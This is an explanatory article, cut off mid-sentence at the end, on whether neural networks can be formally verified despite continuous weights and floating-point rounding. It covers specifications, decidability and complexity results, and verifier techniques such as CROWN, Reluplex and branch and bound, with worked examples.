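# Can neural networks be formally verified despite continuous parameters and floating-point arithmetic?

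## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers apply it to processors, compilers and operating-system kernels, where people wrote the design and can explain its parts. In a neural network, a training procedure adjusts numbers, often millions or billions of them, until the network performs well on examples. Nobody picks any single number for a reason that a proof could cite. Some people doubt that anything can be proved about such a system, often because the numbers are continuous in theory and rounded inside a computer.

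In an online question session with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, in September 2021, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without proven limits on its behavior. Yudkowsky answered that if "enormous inscrutable floating-point vectors" were a key part of the system, it would be very hard to prove any theorem about them that bore on whether the AI would kill everybody. He thought error bounds on the arithmetic were irrelevant to safety, though he did not deny that people could prove them.

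In the online discussion around this exchange, one commenter objected to the blunter view that networks are beyond proof because they are "vectors of floating points". The commenter replied that support vector machines, learning algorithms that separate two classes of examples by the boundary with the widest gap on either side, also produce vectors of floating-point numbers and have a good theory. The commenter saw the lack of a definition of an "aligned" agent as the larger obstacle.

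Written out in steps, the blunt view runs as follows:

1. The parameters of a neural network are continuous quantities.
2. Nobody can check a continuum exhaustively.
3. Computers round, so theorems about real numbers do not apply to them.
4. Therefore nobody can prove anything about a neural network.

Nobody can check a continuum case by case, and computers round. These facts would rule out formal verification of neural networks only if checking cases one at a time were the only way to prove a general statement, and if rounded arithmetic had no theorems of its own. The first assumption is false. For example, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² holds for every pair of real numbers, and nobody proved it by trying them all. The second assumption takes longer to address, and the answer depends on what exactly the proof is about.

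### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network passes its input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function φ to every entry of the result:

z₀ = x,  zₖ = φₖ(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The output N(x) is the vector that the last layer produces. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Verification research deals mostly with the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often has no activation function. A classifier outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

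Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU units, and it computes

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

This network returns the larger of its two inputs, for all real numbers x₁ and x₂. ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and the total is x₂. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, checking these two cases proves the claim for every input.

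Those weights are all 1, −1 or 0, which makes the proof easy. Bollig also gives a second network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, closer to what training would produce. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Judged on those three pairs alone, it approximates the maximum decently. At (−100, −100), however, all three hidden units output zero and the network returns its final bias, 0.07. Although its weights mean nothing to a reader, a short proof shows that the network can never return a negative maximum. The weights on the three hidden units are 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97, all positive, and ReLU is never negative, so the output is at least 0.07 for every pair of real inputs.

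The example also shows how testing differs from proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a test as covering one input vector and a proof as covering every input in a stated region. A single test can refute a general claim, as (−100, −100) does here, but no number of successful tests can prove one over a continuum of inputs.

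What a proof establishes is a specification: a precise statement of what must hold for a network's outputs on every input in a stated set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. The verification problem is then to decide whether

for all x: P(x) implies Q(N(x))

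A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P but whose output N(x) violates Q. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. The engineers who designed it specified properties it should have, including that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of intervals for the five measurements, and Q is a condition on the network's scores for the five advisories.

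Image classifiers rarely allow anything so direct. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if anyone could, there would probably be no need for the network. Researchers therefore specify something weaker. Local robustness is the property that no input within a given distance ε of a given input x changes the network's answer:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: N assigns x′ the same class as x

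The double bars denote a distance, such as Euclidean distance. The formula does not require the network's answer to be correct, so a network that classifies an image of a dog and every nearby image as a cat is robust at that image. Bollig lists other properties that a formula can express: a loan decision should not change when only the applicant's gender changes, and a small network should give the same answers as the large one it replaces.

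Some of the pessimism about proof comes from trying to prove the wrong statement. In another online exchange, a participant said that no one had "the faintest idea" how to prove the behavior of a neural network short of running it. The reply was that this depends on the behavior. People can prove that a classifier's outputs always stay within some well-defined range, but not that it will label the next image correctly, since that may be false.

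A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. It may report a proof, produce a counterexample, or give up. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of its class either way. A verifier that always gives up is sound, so the difficulty is in being sound while still giving answers. The field's annual competition scores tools on both. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

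### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the value ±m × 2ᵉ, where the significand m has a fixed number of binary digits and the exponent e has a limited range. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Ordinary numbers also have a leading 1 that is not stored, so their significands have 24 digits. Each finite floating-point number is an exact fraction. For example, the computer cannot store 0.07 exactly, so it stores a specific fraction very close to it.

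When the exact result of an operation needs more digits than the format has, the computer rounds it. The usual rule, rounding to nearest, picks the closest number in the format, or in a tie, the one whose last binary digit is 0. The largest relative error this can cause is the unit roundoff, u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format, or about 6 parts in 100 million. This error bound can fail for results of very small or very large magnitude. Below roughly 10⁻³⁸, numbers lose significant digits because the exponent can go no lower, which is called underflow. Above roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, results overflow to infinity because the format has no larger finite numbers.

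Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the standard model of these errors. Write fl for the computed result and ∘ for a basic operation such as addition or multiplication. If the result does not overflow, then

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η,  with |δ| ≤ 2⁻²⁴ and |η| ≤ 2⁻¹⁵⁰

Here δ is the relative rounding error. The tiny term η accounts for underflow and is zero for addition and subtraction. Because the formula is a statement about real numbers, mathematicians can reason about a rounded computation with ordinary algebra.

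In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gives 16,777,216. The exact sum, 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits, and the format holds only 24. It lies halfway between the two nearest numbers the format can hold, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the tie rule rounds it to the smaller. If the program then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0 instead of the exact answer, 1. If it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. The order of additions and subtractions can therefore change the result, which never happens in exact arithmetic.

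Bollig's maximum network computes exactly this sum when its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first unit outputs 16,777,216 instead of 16,777,217. The last layer then subtracts 16,777,216, so the program returns 0 instead of 1, the larger input. The proof that the network computes the maximum is correct, but it is about a function on the real numbers, and the program computes a slightly different function.

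### The function, the program and the learning algorithm

A proof about a neural network can concern any of three things: the mathematical function that a fixed set of weights defines, the program that computes this function with rounding, or the learning algorithm that chose the weights. The argument from floating-point numbers does not distinguish between them.

The theorem about the maximum network is about the function the network computes when nothing is rounded. A proof of this kind is called a real-arithmetic proof, and many verifiers produce them. The proof does not depend on the parameters being continuous, because the weights are constants once training has ended and only the inputs vary.

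For the program, Murray proves a theorem about local robustness. Its central quantity is the margin, here the difference between the winning class's score and a rival's. Let m be the margin that the running network computes at an input x, and let L be a bound on how much the exact margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. Rounding can distort the margin at x, by at most some amount E₁, and it can distort it again at any other input within distance ε, by at most E₂. Murray shows how to calculate both amounts from the weights, the input, the distance and the number format. Suppose that for every rival class

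m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

and that a separate check rules out overflow. Then the running program gives the same answer for every floating-point input within ε of x. These are the only inputs in that region that the program can ever receive, so the theorem leaves none out. It assumes rounding to nearest and activation functions that cause no rounding themselves, as ReLU does. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Rounding costs something here, since an input needs a larger margin to pass, but it does not put the program out of reach of theorems.

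The difference between function and program affects how the competition's judges test a reported counterexample. They run it, and for 2026 they fixed one version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, for these tests. If the network's computed output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's claim to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference program also rounds, and that its output may not match the real-arithmetic function that many verifiers assume. They write that every verdict on an input very close to the boundary depends on the implementation.

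Theorems about a learning algorithm have a different shape, because they range over training data. Another participant in the online discussion offered linear regression as a still simpler case than support vector machines, since its proofs are homework for beginners. Put the training inputs into a table X, one example per row, and the values to predict into a vector y. Suppose that no column of X is a combination of the others. Then exactly one weight vector minimizes the squared error ‖Xw − y‖², namely

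w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The proof uses the fact that this w satisfies Xᵀ(Xw − y) = 0. Changing w by any vector v therefore makes the squared error ‖Xw − y‖² + ‖Xv‖², and the added term is positive unless v is zero. The weights are continuous, and the theorem holds for every data set that meets the condition.

Such a theorem does not establish whether a particular trained model meets a given specification, and we cannot use a robustness proof for one trained network to predict what the next training run will produce. The commenter's comparison with support vector machines is therefore a good reply to the claim that continuous, learned parameters rule out theorems. It does not settle whether deep networks have a comparable theory of learning, but verifying a trained network does not require one.

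## Continuous weights and inputs: is the question decidable?

Only the inputs of a trained network vary, so the objection that continuous values make proof impossible concerns statements of the form "for all real x". Logicians can test this objection precisely by asking whether such statements are decidable. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps.

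*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. A tool must ask people for help, accept only some programs, or sometimes fail to give an answer. But Rice's theorem is about programs in general, including those that may loop forever. A feedforward network has no open-ended loops, because it runs through the same fixed list of layers for every input.

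Real-valued weights and inputs do not by themselves make the question undecidable. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement built from real variables, addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It works by replacing a statement about all x with an equivalent one that does not mention x. For example, "x² + bx + c > 0 for every real x" is equivalent to b² < 4c, which takes one multiplication on each side to check. Logicians have proved that no such algorithm exists for the same kind of statement about whole numbers.

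ReLU networks can be described in Tarski's language because their stored weights are fractions and y = ReLU(z) can be written as "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0". It is therefore decidable whether such a network satisfies a specification written with polynomials. Tarski's algorithm is far too slow to use on a real network, but much simpler mathematics is enough when the specification is linear.

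### A finite number of linear pieces

At any input x, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its number through, or off, giving zero. An activation pattern is a list of which units are on. Once we fix the pattern, each unit is linear, so the network's output is Ax + c for some matrix A and vector c that we can calculate from its parameters. The inputs that produce this pattern are the solutions of n linear inequalities, one for each of the n units. A ReLU network therefore consists of finitely many linear functions, each on a region with flat sides.

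Suppose a specification requires an output y to be at most 5 for every input in some box. For each pattern, we maximize y over the inputs in the box that produce it. This is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and algorithms can solve it exactly in time polynomial in its size. If any maximum exceeds 5, we have a counterexample; otherwise, we have a proof that the specification holds for every real input in the box.

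Bollig's maximum network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), shows the method at work. To prove that its output N is never less than x₁, we maximize x₁ − N for each pattern and check that the result is never positive:

| Units on | Region | N | x₁ − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, second | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ | 0 |
| first, third | x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ | 0 |
| second | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ | x₁ − x₂, at most 0 |
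| third | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₂ | x₁ − x₂, at most 0 |

Three units have eight patterns in all. The other four require x₂ = 0, where the output is the same as in the table.

A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. A computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check that many. The number of cases is still finite, however, and many patterns may be impossible. Practical verifiers also rule out large groups of patterns at once.

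### Where the difficulty comes from

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues stated that finding counterexamples for ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

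Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because a counterexample serves as a short proof, which can be checked by running the network on it. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and their argument put no limit on how many digits are needed to write them down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit, and then use a linear program to determine whether any input with that pattern is a counterexample. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, however many real-valued inputs the network has. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the same work, supplies the missing limit on digits and extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

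The other half of the proof shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of m clauses about n true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange turn any such list into a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs x₁, …, xₙ lie between 0 and 1:

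y = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

For clause j, the sum sⱼ contains xᵢ for each plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. The question is whether y can equal n/2.

Each bracket equals the distance from xᵢ to ½, which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. The second sum can only lower y. So y equals n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause contributes zero, which means every clause is true. For the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", the target is 3/2. The input (0, 1, 0) satisfies both clauses and gives 3/2. The input (0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives 1/2, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

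Katz and colleagues originally used a small subnetwork to force each real input to be either 0 or 1, but every input between 0 and 1 also passed its test. They later repaired this half of their proof in a different way.

The hard instances are those that force continuous inputs to be either 0 or 1. Similarly, linear programs over real numbers can be solved in polynomial time, but requiring whole-number solutions makes the problem NP-hard. Finite precision does not make verification easier in general, and low-precision arithmetic can make it even harder.

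Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard when every ReLU unit has a single input with a nonzero weight, and when the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Trained networks easily meet such conditions. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks and specifications, so an individual network may still be easy to verify.

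Until October 2026, researchers often drew a stronger conclusion from hardness proofs like this one by assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. That month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, the new algorithm takes 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, times a polynomial. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

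This removes a common argument that verification must take exponential time, but it does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer. The algorithm also solves logical formulas, not networks, and translating a network into a formula can add so many variables that the gain disappears.

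### Smooth activation functions

Some networks replace ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. These functions use exponentials, as does softmax in language models. Tarski's algorithm does not cover exponentials. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when we add the function eˣ, and logicians have worked on this question since the 1950s.

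Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that for a certain set of activation functions, verification is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. If the answer is yes, verification is decidable because each step y = σ(x) in a network can be written as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, a statement in Tarski's extended language. An algorithm that decides whether statements in that language are true could therefore verify the network.

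For the other direction, they assume a perfect verifier and use it to decide statements about exponentials. The trick is to build a logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

because σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so networks that can express logarithms can also express products. From these the proof builds the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and an earlier theorem of Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie shows that deciding statements about this function is enough to answer Tarski's question.

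The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, a rarely used activation function equal to ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Isac and colleagues acknowledge that the second direction of their theorem needs this term. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, the theorem therefore shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, not that a negative answer would make it undecidable. They also report an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

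Tarski's question was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described a positive answer as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is positive if Schanuel's conjecture holds. That conjecture limits the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. This matters because an algorithm has to recognize when an expression equals exactly zero. Computing enough digits will show that a nonzero expression is not zero, but no finite number of zero digits can prove that an expression is exactly zero.

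Isac and colleagues note that real arithmetic becomes undecidable when we add the exponential function, the sine function and the constants π and ln 2. The sine of πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so the extended language can express statements about whole-number arithmetic, which is undecidable. They also cite undecidability results for some graph neural networks, which take sets of linked items as input, and for some questions about a neural network that repeatedly interacts with an environment.

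A small tolerance avoids Tarski's question. Suppose that the inputs fill a bounded box and that the specification requires N(x) < 0 throughout it. This form is less special than it looks, since Isac and colleagues show how to fold a specification made of many linear conditions into a single output by adding a few units. For a chosen ε > 0, we ask the verifier to establish one of two statements:

- N(x) < 0 for every x in the box.
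- N(x) ≥ −ε for some x in the box.

At least one of them is always true, and sometimes both are. To find a true one, let L be a bound on how much N can change per unit of distance. Lay a grid over the box so fine that every input lies within ε/(4L) of a grid point, and compute N at each grid point to within ε/4. If every computed value is below −ε/2, then N is below −ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = 0 everywhere in the box, so the first statement is true. Otherwise some computed value is at least −ε/2, so N is at least −3ε/4 at that grid point, and the second statement is true.

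This method always finishes, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With only ten points per pixel, a 28-by-28-pixel image would need 10⁷⁸⁴ grid points. Isac and colleagues cite a result that the tolerant problem is NP-complete for a broad class of activation functions, including sigmoid and ReLU.

We can also repeat the procedure with ever smaller values of ε. If the largest value of N in the box is negative, the procedure returns the first statement once ε is small enough. If it is positive, some grid point will eventually have a computed value larger than the possible error, and that point is a counterexample. The procedure runs forever only if the largest value is exactly zero, so for a specification of this kind on a bounded box, Tarski's question matters only in that case.

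### Proofs that hold for a range of weights

Weights can vary in a specification too. Write N_w for the network with weights and biases w, and let B be a box of values around the trained ones. The statement to prove is then

for all w in B and all x: P(x) implies Q(N_w(x))

The proof that Bollig's second network never returns less than 0.07 is already of this kind. It shows that every network of this shape returns at least its final bias, as long as no output weight is negative. The proof does not use the weights in the hidden layer.

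A short calculation gives a bound for the exact maximum network over a box around all its parameters. The network has six weights and three biases in the hidden layer, and three weights and one bias in the output layer. Let each of these 13 numbers change by at most r, and let both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The number entering each hidden unit then changes by at most 3r, because the two weights and the bias each contribute at most r. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each hidden unit's output also changes by at most 3r.

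The three original output weights are 1, 1 and −1, so these changes move the final output by at most 9r. The changes in the output weights add at most r, because the original hidden outputs sum to the larger input, which is at most 1. The final bias adds at most another r, and the products of two changes add at most 9r². The total is

11r + 9r²

For r = 0.001, this bound is 0.011009, so every network in this 13-dimensional box returns a number within 0.011009 of the true maximum for every pair of real inputs between 0 and 1. The bound still holds after small errors in storing the weights or further training, as long as the weights stay inside the box. But in a deep network, such simple bounds can grow from layer to layer, so the box may have to be very small.

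When both weights and inputs vary, the network multiplies unknowns together, so linear programs no longer describe it exactly. Polynomial equations and inequalities still can, at least for ReLU networks, so Tarski's algorithm can in principle decide these questions as well.

### Exact training

Training also involves multiplying unknowns together, because the weights of one layer multiply outputs that depend on the unknown weights of another, and this makes continuity a real difficulty. In 2021 Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow studied whether some choice of weights brings a network's total error on its training data down to a given threshold. They proved that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients has a real solution.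 Tarski's algorithm can decide it, but complexity theorists expect it to be harder than anything in NP.

Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues later proved the same for fully connected networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units. They also showed that some sets of rational training data require irrational weights for an optimal fit.

A network with no ReLU units at all is enough to see how irrational weights arise. Take two inputs, one hidden unit that passes its number on unchanged, two outputs and no biases. The training data ask for (1, 1) at the input (1, 0), and for (1, 0) at the input (0, 1). Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights into the hidden unit. For any choice of these two, ordinary algebra gives the best output weights, and the remaining squared error is

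3 − [(w₁ + w₂)² + w₁²] / (w₁² + w₂²)

This is smallest when t = w₁/w₂ is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, which is the positive solution of t² = t + 1. The golden ratio is irrational, so w₁ and w₂ cannot both be rational. Floating-point numbers are rational, so no floating-point weights are optimal for this network.

The guess-and-check argument for verification does not carry over to exact training, because optimal weights may have no finite decimal or binary expansion to guess. But a verifier doesn't have to find the optimal weights. It only checks the floating-point weights that the training program produced. In the example, the program might store w₁ as the floating-point number nearest to 1.618034 and w₂ as exactly 1. These weights are not optimal, but they are rational, and every linear specification for the resulting network is decidable.

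## How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Checking every activation pattern would settle whether a ReLU network meets a linear specification, but even 300 ReLU units allow far too many patterns to check. Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs. If an output must be at least 0 and its calculated lower bound over the region is 0.2, the verifier doesn't need to check the individual patterns in that region.

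A network with two ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ − h₂

The specification is that y ≥ 0 for every input in this square. It holds with no margin, because whenever x₂ = 0, both hidden units output x₁ and y is exactly 0. The calculations below treat all numbers as exact and ignore the verifier's own rounding errors.

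### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals through the layers. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into the interval from 0 to 1. The lower bound on y is the smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂, or 0 − 1, so this method proves that y ≥ −1.

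This takes little more computation than running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper ends. The resulting bound is sound but too weak to prove the specification. For y to equal −1, h₁ would have to be 0, which happens only at the input (0, 0), and h₂ would have to be 1, which happens only at (1, 0). No single input meets both conditions, but interval propagation can't rule out −1 because it doesn't use the fact that both units receive the same input. In a deep network this imprecision compounds from layer to layer, and the intervals often become too wide to prove anything useful.

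### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps a record of how each unit depends on the inputs. The number entering h₁ is never negative in the square, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. Researchers call such a unit stable. The unit h₂ is unstable, because x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. On a graph, ReLU follows the horizontal axis from −1 to 0 and then rises to the point (1, 1). The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) never passes below it, so

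h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

For an unstable unit whose input z lies between l and u, the same line is ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). This is an example of a relaxation: a simpler set or function that encloses the exact one, so that a bound on it also bounds the original. Putting the two facts together gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest at (0, 0), where it is −0.5. The relaxation halves the error of the intervals, but it still allows h₂ to be as large as 0.5 at an input where its true value is 0.

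An algorithm called CROWN does this for networks with many layers by working backwards from the output. It starts by writing the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with a linear function that lies below it, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with one that lies above it. It repeats this step for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The smallest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its interval.

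The line above an unstable ReLU unit is fixed, but the verifier can choose the line below it, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every α between 0 and 1. For example, to bound ReLU(z) − z from below for z between −1 and 1, α = 0 gives −1, while α = 1 gives the exact answer, 0. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound, so the search cannot make the proof unsound, even if it stops early.

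Straight lines can also enclose a sigmoid or tanh curve. A verifier can therefore prove many properties of smooth networks even though the question about the exponential function remains open. That question matters only for guaranteeing that the verifier will settle every case.

Some tools instead use zonotopes, which describe a set of values as a center plus a sum of shared error terms. When two units depend on the same input, they share an error term, and the shared part can cancel when the network subtracts one unit from the other. With the usual enclosure of ReLU, a zonotope also gives y ≥ −0.5 in the example.

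### Splitting into cases

To finish the proof, we split the square along the line where x₁ − x₂ changes sign.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂.

Neither expression can be negative in the square, so y ≥ 0 for every real input.

A mixed-integer program can express both cases at once. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For h₂ we introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

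h₂ ≥ 0,  h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂,  h₂ ≤ a,  h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a

Setting a = 1 forces h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and setting a = 0 forces h₂ = 0. General-purpose solvers can search for the smallest y under these constraints. The description is exact only when a has to be a whole number, but the solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is the relaxation from before.

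Reluplex, introduced by Katz and colleagues in 2017, delays splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Suppose we use it to search for an input with y below 0. It might first try x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which gives y = −1 but violates h₂ = ReLU(0). Lowering h₂ to 0 raises y to 0. Raising x₁ − x₂ to 1 instead requires the input (1, 0), where h₁ is 1 and y is again 0. If repairs to the same unit keep failing, Reluplex splits on that unit and treats the two cases separately. In this example, neither case allows y below 0, which proves the property. A later tool, Marabou, builds on Reluplex.

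Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The system chooses among the networks based on its previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The modern benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

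The 2017 study also found real faults. One property requires that, when vertical separation is large and the system has previously advised a weak left turn, the network either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violates this property.

By 2025, three tools could each settle all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and one of them, nnenum, often needed less than three seconds. Kaulen and colleagues list 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks fail about a quarter of these checks.

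### Branch and bound

Exact solvers become slow when many units are unstable, while relaxations are fast but often inconclusive. Branch and bound combines the two. It splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until it has proved them all or found a counterexample:

1. Calculate a bound for the current region with a relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the specification there, discard the region.
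3. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is none in sight, split the region in two and return to step 1 with each half.

For the small network, the first bound is −0.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. It then obtains a bound of 0 in both cases and stops. A verifier only needs to split on unstable units. In the worst case it may still have to check every activation pattern, but a good bound early in the search can rule out very many of them at once.

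The verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. In the example, cutting the square into four leaves only the box at the corner (0, 0) unproven, where the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25. Each further halving of the sides halves the error. After six halvings in total, the bound is about −0.008, which is enough to prove y ≥ −0.01, but no finite number of halvings proves y ≥ 0. Splitting on the ReLU unit proves y ≥ 0 in one step, because the relaxation becomes exact once the sign of the unit's input is known. Input splitting still works well when a network has few inputs and the specification holds with some margin. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, splits inputs in small problems and ReLU units in larger networks.

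A case can also supply information that a bound over the whole square would miss. Take Bollig's maximum network with both inputs between 0 and 1, in the case where x₁ ≤ x₂. The output is x₂, and to prove that it is at least x₁ we need x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0. Over the whole square, x₂ − x₁ can be as low as −1. But in this case x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so adding a multiple of it can only lower the total:

x₂ − x₁ ≥ (x₂ − x₁) + β(x₁ − x₂) for every β ≥ 0

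Choosing β = 1 makes the right-hand side 0, which completes the proof. The β-CROWN algorithm attaches one such multiplier to every split and adjusts the multipliers and slopes by gradient ascent. This requires no separate linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can handle many cases in parallel.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, combines these methods. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and can use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. If it rules out every counterexample in which, say, unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off, it records that combination and skips all later cases that contain it.

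### Lipschitz bounds

Another method asks how fast the output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. For a matrix W, let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and biases do not affect distances at all, so a network with k layers satisfies

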